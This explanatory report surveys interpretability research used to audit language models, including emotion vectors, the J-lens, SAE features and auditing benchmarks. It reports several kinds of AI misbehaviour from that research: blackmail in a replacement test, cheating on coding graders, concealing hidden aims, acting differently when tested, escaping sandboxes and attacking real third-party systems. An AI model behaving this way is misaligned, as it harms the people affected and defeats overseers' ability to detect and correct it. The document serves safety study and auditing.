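In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also applied the method to emotions. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average across all emotions.

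Even with matched topics, the vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and removed these directions from every emotion vector. In the flattery example, if neutral texts varied mainly in cheerfulness, this step would turn (4, 3) into (4, 0). The step can't remove a confound that doesn't vary in the neutral texts, and they expect some confounds to remain.

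One of their checks rules out most explanations based on vocabulary. In a prompt where a user says they took Tylenol and their pain is gone, changing the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg raised the "terrified" score in the later layers, though only one digit had changed. The team also asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and ranked the activities using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

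The effects on misbehaviour were larger. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding "calm" also lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether the mood is good or bad. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced blackmail, but only because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead.

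Steering also changed how often the model cheated on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate rose from about 5% with the "desperate" direction strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one transcript with "desperate" added, the model cheated but its text showed no visible emotion. Because the researchers added the desperation themselves, this example doesn't show how often desperation leads to cheating without appearing in the text when there is no steering.

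These vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current stretch of text, whoever has it, so an auditor could easily misread their scores as the model's own mood. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" score rose sharply while the model was reading the executive's plea to keep his affair private. When the team built new vectors from dialogues, the direction for the current speaker's emotion was nearly at right angles to the direction for the other speaker's. The label "angry" therefore applies to at least two directions, and the team found none specific to the Assistant.

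The team also trained a probe to detect an emotion that a character feels throughout a dialogue, even while hiding it. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The probe had a harder target than the differences of means, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. But the result shows that a good score on held-out examples can mean little when those examples share the quirks of the training set.

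### The J-lens

Named directions can be built without contrasting examples. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) computed one for every token in a model's vocabulary by finding which changes to an activation would make the model more likely to output that token, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

A small change to an activation at layer ℓ shifts the final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. For very small changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The J-lens averages this matrix over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

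J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t

The model already has a matrix, W, that turns a final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of W × J(ℓ) is therefore a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale it, apply W and list the highest-scoring tokens. The averaging is meant to preserve the model's general tendency to produce a word and remove effects specific to a single prompt.

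The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it seems to matter a lot for reasoning. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a broader test, the researchers tried each swap of countries, months, animals or numbers on several different questions, and only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded.

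Gurnee and colleagues also analyzed directions built by averaging. For each of many concepts, they made a vector from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracted the average over other concepts. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. To compare the two parts, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and used each part to swap in a different item, with both parts scaled to equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Most of a difference-of-means vector may therefore have little to do with what the model can report about the concept.

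What lies outside the J-space may still matter for other things the model does. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Routine processing apparently doesn't depend on the J-space, and the researchers warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not either, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious with the J-lens can't rule out such a behaviour.

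The lens also gave readable signs of trouble in two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. One had learned to exploit biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens for this model even on neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. Neither word appeared with the older logit lens, which skips the correction by J(ℓ). But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them in a list made up largely of words like "chat" and "assistant".

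The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When asked for an ordinary credit-card number checker, it showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. Much of this signal was already present after the model had trained on documents describing cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect those documents rather than what the model was about to do.

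The J-lens has a fixed vocabulary of single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words that the auditor has to connect. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, but Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings for open models, and *J-Space*, an outside explainer, tries to reproduce a small example.

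### Named directions and SAE features

A difference of means gives an auditor one concept at a time, while an SAE gives thousands or millions of features at once. The J-lens is in between, with one direction per token. An SAE feature's label needs testing after it is assigned. A named direction is built from labelled examples, which already give some evidence that it tracks the concept, but only for the kinds of text in those examples. The auditor needs new texts to expose a confound.

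The two approaches sometimes find similar structure. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors varied mainly from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited, and they report that Wu and colleagues found the same organisation using SAE features. The individual directions may still differ. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this organisation and thought that even a simple numerical representation of the emotion words might reproduce it.

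The J-lens study compared SAE features with J-lens directions more directly. Only a small fraction of SAE features pointed along the J-space, and the others mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping. The next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Among the SAE features, it amplified those best aligned with the J-space most, and in some layers it amplified them more than the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because an SAE isn't restricted to single tokens.

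To build a direction from examples, an auditor must already suspect the fault. An auditor who suspects sycophancy can write flattering and plain replies and compute a direction from them, but can't write examples of a fault that nobody has thought of. The J-lens can bring up a word the auditor didn't expect, but only if the concept has one. An SAE can learn a feature for a concept without a name, though the auditor still has to notice that feature among the others and work out what it means.

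## What have developers found by reading features in their own models?

OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that helps control whether a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one subject starts misbehaving in others. Anthropic found features which suggest that its Claude models can tell when they are being tested, sometimes without saying so in their output. It also reports that one model internally represented some of its actions as forbidden while taking them. These are self-reported case studies in which the developers chose what to investigate and publish, and nobody has an independent record of what the models were representing to check these findings against.

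### From a worrying transcript to a tested feature

Suppose a model has deleted files without permission, and its developer wants to know why. An SAE can list hundreds of active features for each token of the transcript, so the developer has to rank them. Ranking by activation strength is simple, but it favours strong features even when they have little to do with the deletion. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes gradient attribution, which ranks features by their estimated effect. Anthropic applied it to an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

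Let y be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the token that begins the delete command. The gradient g measures how y responds to small changes in the activation. Removing feature i subtracts its strength zᵢ times its direction dᵢ from the activation, so y falls by approximately

zᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

In an invented example, a "file management" feature with strength 10 and dᵢ · g = 0.01 has an estimated effect of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A "security bypass" feature with strength 2 and dᵢ · g = 0.5 has an estimated effect of 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it ranks higher although it is less active. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the developer still has to remove the feature to check its actual effect.

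Another ranking compares two versions of the model, for example before and after fine-tuning. The developer runs both on the same text and calculates, for each feature,

Δᵢ = mean zᵢ after − mean zᵢ before

This comparison, called model diffing, filters out features that are equally active in both versions, such as those for English or the layout of an email. It can miss new directions, because an SAE trained on the earlier version may have no features for them. It can also produce false leads. If a dictionary has a million features and one in a thousand passes the threshold by chance, the developer gets a thousand false leads, and some will probably have alarming labels.

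The developer then searches a large body of text for passages that activate each candidate feature, to work out what it responds to. Finally, the developer steers with the feature or ablates it. A useful control is to make equally large changes along random features, because any large change to an activation can disrupt a model.

### The toxic persona feature

OpenAI used this procedure to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by training a model to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported the same effect from fine-tuning on incorrect answers in each of many other subjects.

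The researchers compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to misaligned characters. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was particularly effective at controlling the misalignment. Steering towards it made a model misaligned, which shows that the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Steering away from it suppressed misalignment in a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned, so the behaviour after fine-tuning depends at least partly on that direction.

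The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the researchers' ordinary evaluation found any misalignment. That evaluation judged a sample of the model's answers, so it could easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives one harmful answer in a thousand, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A feature's strength can be measured on every token, so its average can rise while harmful answers are still too rare to appear in the sample. This is probably the study's most useful result for an auditor. But the researchers could check the warning because they knew which models they had misaligned. A developer watching an ordinary training run would have to decide how large a rise is worrying without that knowledge.

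Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a small amount of good data reversed the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the harmful fine-tuning had strengthened a character the model could already play, since a little unrelated training seems unlikely to remove a newly learned set of aims.

Researchers outside OpenAI have since found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report that misalignment fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%, and brought the rates in misaligned models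 nearly back to their original levels.

The same team searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text that activated these features. The search kept returning stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. These documents are plausible sources of the features, but the search alone can't show that the model learned the features from them.

This follow-up gives the persona result better support than any other finding in this section. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's readings of Claude in the same way because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

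### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic's best-known use of features concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on a model released in 2025, compares the model's internals during training and describes an experiment in suppressing this recognition.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features activated on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often.

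Transformer concluded that the model appeared to have learned to recognise when it was being set up and to avoid behaviour that AI safety researchers dislike. The features' growth alone doesn't establish this, because a model can get better at representing suspicious emails without learning to behave well only in tests. The steering result is stronger evidence, since it connects the features to behaviour.

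Even so, misbehaviour may rise after steering because the model no longer recognises the test, because steering disrupts the model more generally, or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 tests normally, in 10 when researchers suppress its test-related features, and in 6 when they suppress random features by the same amount. Recognising the test may then have prevented only four of the eight extra cases, because general disruption could account for the other four.

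Suppressing random features for comparison can't rule out a more specific explanation. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" may help the model recognize tests, but it may also make the model cautious about fraudulent messages. Suppressing it could then cause misbehaviour by reducing that caution, even if the model had never treated the emails as a test. Running the same suppression on ordinary tasks that involve scams would show how much general caution the model loses.

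If misbehaviour doesn't rise, that isn't fully reassuring either, because the model may also represent the test along directions that the researchers didn't alter, and it may still recognise a test after it stops writing about one. Anthropic ran the experiment in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and in longer audit conversations. Using both settings makes it less likely that a result depends on one set of prompts, but both are still tests.

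### Deception by omission

Anthropic again suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, and used features to investigate specific answers. The system card describes cases in which the model deceived by omitting either worrying information about Anthropic or worrying instructions it had received after a failure in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and users.

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a model left something out to mislead the reader or because the information seemed unimportant. Anthropic therefore monitored feature activations during these answers. If features for concealment were active when the model omitted the information, that would favour the explanation that it was misleading the reader. But those features could also be active because the omitted information was itself about concealment. Comparing the answer with one in which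 the model reads the same material and reports it would help distinguish these cases.

The card also discusses what Anthropic calls the "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". Because of this conflation, a feature labelled "deception" can activate when a model is openly playing a part. This is the opposite of the error in DeLeeuw and colleagues' tests, where deception features mostly stayed inactive while a model lied in a game. An auditor who monitors a deception feature across many conversations would need to check whether the user had asked for fiction.

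### Actions that the model represents as forbidden

In 2026, Anthropic went from studying selected answers to monitoring Claude Mythos Preview's activations across large numbers of transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The model's system card also examines overly aggressive actions and attempts to hide them. In one case, the model hid a way around its permissions, and in another, it hid that it had seen the correct answer to its task.

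*White-Box Interpretability* lists labels for the features that Anthropic used, such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It is easy to read too much into these labels. Like the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues built, a guilt feature may respond to anyone's guilt in the text. If so, its activation during a cover-up would show that the model represented the situation as involving guilt, not that the model felt guilty.

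Anthropic also describes a "dual role" for features of "transgressive action". Such a feature could push the model towards a forbidden action, or it could represent that the action is forbidden and help to prevent it. In the second case, a developer who suppressed the feature as a danger signal could make the model behave worse. The feature's activation is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer has to amplify and suppress the feature and count the forbidden actions each time.

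Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's system card for the model states that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". If so, explaining the rules more clearly to the model may not help much, since it already represents the action as a violation.

The claim needs evidence that the features respond to the violation itself rather than to words associated with it. A transcript of a forbidden action often contains phrases such as "permission denied", and Ma and colleagues showed that a few words can easily activate features that seem to represent something deeper. A good test would give the model the same commands and error messages in two versions of a task, only one of which authorises the action. A feature that tracks transgression should be active only in the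 version without authorisation.

### Unspoken awareness of being graded

Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5 card that the model often shows awareness of being evaluated or reasons about being graded, and that this doesn't always appear in its text. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from Anthropic's report. In coding environments with a high risk of models cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and the blog describes 6% as actively exploitative. The awareness was almost always absent from the model's text, and it affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

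The 24% comes from an interpretability tool, so how close it is to the true rate depends on the tool's errors. If the tool flags 80% of the episodes in which the model represents being graded and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a reading of 24% implies a true rate of 20%. If it wrongly flags 20% of the others, the true rate is about 7%. Measuring these error rates directly requires knowing when the model really represents being graded. Comparing two models with the same tool may be more informative than either figure alone, as long as the tool's error rates are the same for both.

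Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Sonnet 5 also mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did. But Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour, though it considers the trend worth watching closely.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards, continued the trend. Both expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

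Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The decline could come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both.

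Outside evaluators have faced the same question. After a serious incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, both examined why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Suppressing the relevant features is one of the few available ways to separate these explanations, so the controls on these experiments matter a great deal.

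### Investigating real incidents

The incident happened during a cybersecurity test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

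Anthropic had already investigated four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were doing similar exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed some transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident.

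The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic therefore found these incidents by searching text rather than by noticing alarming features. Features are more likely to help explain why the model acted as it did.

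The fourth incident shows how hard that question is. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the target of its exercise by giving it a duplicate IP address. The model tried and failed eight times to abandon the task, and eventually attacked a third party's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered the possibility of an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model called the machine a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time.

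Both kinds of evidence rely on the model's own words. The written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the attack, and a later answer may be a fresh guess about the transcript. A direction that separates "this machine belongs to the exercise" from "this machine belongs to somebody else" would let investigators check what the model represented during the attack. They would first have to test the direction on cases where they know which description the model has accepted, and such cases are hard to construct.

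Despite years of work on reading Claude's internals, Anthropic became less certain about the safety of its models after the incident disclosures. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to this uncertainty.

### What developers now want from interpretability

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise at several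 levels of abstraction.

One reason is that reading a model's text may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to develop and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The other main reason is the incidents, because investigating them often depends on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which part of its situation drove the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

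Decomposition into features is therefore no longer the team's main goal, but features remain useful for monitoring and investigation, which don't require a complete list of them. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, still included work on a new kind of SAE that averages over a turn of conversation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic introduced tools that describe activations in sentences and remarked that the results of older tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

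Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, after publishing negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly addresses AI safety problems and measures its progress by experiment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as its first example. That experiment suits the new approach well because it needed only a few directions related to tests and a way to suppress them.

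On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

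Outside researchers with access to a developer's models could repeat its feature readings, run the missing controls and look at cases that the developer didn't select. How much the public learns will depend on the terms of their access. Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

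## Do features help auditors find faults that were planted on purpose?

Features helped in an audit of one deliberately flawed model, where a researcher using an SAE found the decisive evidence within 90 minutes. But a simple text search could find the same evidence, and SAE features gave an automated auditor little benefit on a later benchmark of 56 flawed models.

Both tests used model organisms because the faults in a real model aren't known in advance. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with Claude, that result doesn't show whether the model is sound or the auditor missed a fault. Researchers who plant a fault know what the auditor should find, so they can count how often auditors miss it. They can also run the same audit with and without SAE features to see what the features add.

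### A model trained to please its graders

Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human ratings. Their scores are sometimes wrong, and a chatbot could learn to exploit the mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers planted this fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained the model on documents, written by another model, that presented all 52 as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five for testing. The model also exploited biases that this second stage had never rewarded. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that the documents described them as ways to get high scores from reward models, so the researchers concluded that the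 model had learned a general aim of getting high scores, not just 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted this aim, so they also trained it to conceal it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After some open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. The team then had to explain what caused that behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

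The three teams with access to both the model and a sample of its training data gave the correct explanation and identified the biases. The fourth team, which could not see the training data, failed. The successful teams all found the very small part of the data that described the biases. They could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

The teams used several methods besides SAEs. When they asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it gave a rating of 8.5 out of 10. When they began its answer with text from an imaginary private scratchpad, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. Training a model to keep a secret in ordinary conversation evidently doesn't stop every unusual prompt from revealing it.

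### What the SAE added to a text search

The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features. One was most active on training documents about biases in reward models. The researcher could see from these documents what the feature responded to, without having to trust a short label.

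This method may not have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding, because the prompt and the documents were both about AI systems with unintended behaviour. A feature for that subject might be active on both even if the model had no secret. Anthropic tested this explanation with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The same prompt worked just as well when used as a search query, with no access to the model.

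The SAE did better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes, so it can't link the behaviour to a document the way the SAE can. While the model writes the recipe, features for reward-model biases are active alongside the features for cooking. The researchers turned the bias features on and off and found that these were partly responsible for the chocolate.

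The omelette result comes from the follow-up study of eight auditing techniques, which the researchers carried out when they already knew what the planted fault was. An auditor who didn't know would have to pick the bias features out from the others. That might not be very hard here, since reward models have no obvious connection to an omelette recipe. It would be harder if the fault concerned the same subject as the model's response, for example, if the model tended to give dangerous cooking advice.

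Anthropic doesn't recommend drawing strong conclusions from how the four teams compared. A real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model. Anthropic also says the work doesn't establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

### Replacing the human auditors with agents

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In 2025, Anthropic therefore built investigator agents, which are language models that run an audit by themselves. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that can chat with the model, search its training data and read its features. The paper reports that this agent solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early hypothesis.

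Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Running more agents is not enough by itself, because the auditor still has to recognise which report is correct. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 75% of the time, but the auditor won't necessarily pick that one.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were crucial to winning the auditing game. This is encouraging for features, but the result comes from the same model and the same incriminating documents as the game with human auditors. Anthropic has since also used that model organism to test natural language autoencoders.

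### Forty-three features that separate concealment from confession

Researchers later released a public copy of the model organism based on Llama 3.3 70B. An independent researcher used it to look for features that are active when the model hides its aim. Each of the 3,573 pairs in the data contained two answers to the same prompt, one that concealed the aim and one that confessed it. For every answer, the researcher averaged the activations at layer 50 over all tokens and ran the average through an SAE with 65,536 features.

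To limit false positives, the researcher divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features, which gives about 0.00000076. The researcher reported that 43 features passed this threshold and were more active during concealment, but the difference disappeared when activity was averaged over the whole conversation.

The features may respond more to phrasing than to concealment. One was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on compliments such as "That's an excellent question". An evasive answer is likely to contain more of these phrases than a confession does. When the unmodified Llama model processed the same answers, the second feature's difference between evasive answers and confessions was still half as large, even though this model had no hidden aim. Another of the 43 features showed almost no difference in the unmodified model,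 which makes it a better candidate for something the training introduced.

The statistics also need checking. One of the five features listed as passing the threshold has a reported p-value about six times the threshold. The write-up describes a test for paired data, but the published code runs a test for independent groups. The SAE was trained on single-token activations, so an average over a whole answer is an unusual input for it. The researcher also didn't steer or ablate any of the features, so the study doesn't show that they contribute to the concealment.

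Even if all 43 features are real signs of concealment, finding them required thousands of confessions for comparison. An auditor who has those confessions already knows the secret. The features would be useful only if they also worked on other models with other secrets, and nobody has shown that they do.

### Fifty-six models with known faults

One model organism can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which played a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user in every conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

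The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. In transcript distillation, the model learns from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 documents that describe PRISM-4 as having the behaviour, and then behaves that way when told that it is PRISM-4.

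To train models not to confess, the researchers collected conversations in which an attacker got a model to reveal its secret, and rewrote the answers to remove the secret. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which worked better, also trains it away from the original confessions. In an earlier post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on transcripts, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

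The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it gets one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a judge model marks any of them as right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

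| Tools given to the agent | How they work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only (the default) | The agent writes messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues answers that begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
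| The same three tools without scaffolding | The agent has to write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads the results of another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees answers with and without an added "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

In a scaffolded tool, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent sees all the results. The three scaffolded tools scored highest of the 13, even though none of them needs access to the target's activations. SAE features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

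The best tool, scaffolded text completion, has a less general lead than the table suggests. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs against document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% against those with KTO. Since each of the four versions has 14 models, its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models, which is below the default agent's overall score. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text.

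White-box tools, which use the target's activations, also did better on models trained on documents. On document-trained models with SFT, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models trained on transcripts, the rate stayed at roughly 34%. The original auditing game also used a model trained on documents. These results suggest that a fault is easier to find from a model's internals when the model was trained on descriptions of it. Such descriptions may also have produced the J-lens signals in the cheating model.

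### How the agent used SAE features

The AuditBench agent received a fixed list of labelled features and had no training data to check them against, so it couldn't use the SAE as the fastest human team had. To make the list, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target on 50 general prompts designed to bring out hidden behaviour, took its activations at layer 50, and kept the 50 strongest features on each token. They used a public SAE from Goodfire, trained on Llama before anyone planted the faults.

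A list like this is too long to read. A single prompt of 20 tokens gives 1,000 entries, and 50 such prompts give 50,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore filtered the list in two stages. It first removed features whose labels described only syntax or other low-level properties. It then scored each token from 0 to 1 on how well its remaining features fitted a common theme. The researchers discarded every token that scored below 0.4, a threshold they chose by testing on 12 of the targets.

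The second filter favours tokens whose features share a single theme, so it could easily discard useful evidence. In the omelette example, a feature for reward-model biases was suspicious because it did not fit with the cooking features around it, and the filter might discard such a token. The filter improved the evidence on the 12 test models, but those results can't show how it would affect the evidence for every kind of fault.

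Ranking features by strength also favours those for AI and goals, because a general question about an AI system's goals activates them strongly in any version of Llama. Model diffing would filter these features out, and a reference atlas of normal features might also help, but the AuditBench tool used neither.

The SAE helped most with a model that criticises AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. This version had learned the behaviour from documents and had been trained with SFT not to confess it. The default agent never found the fault in 16 runs, but with the SAE it succeeded in three. The list included features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

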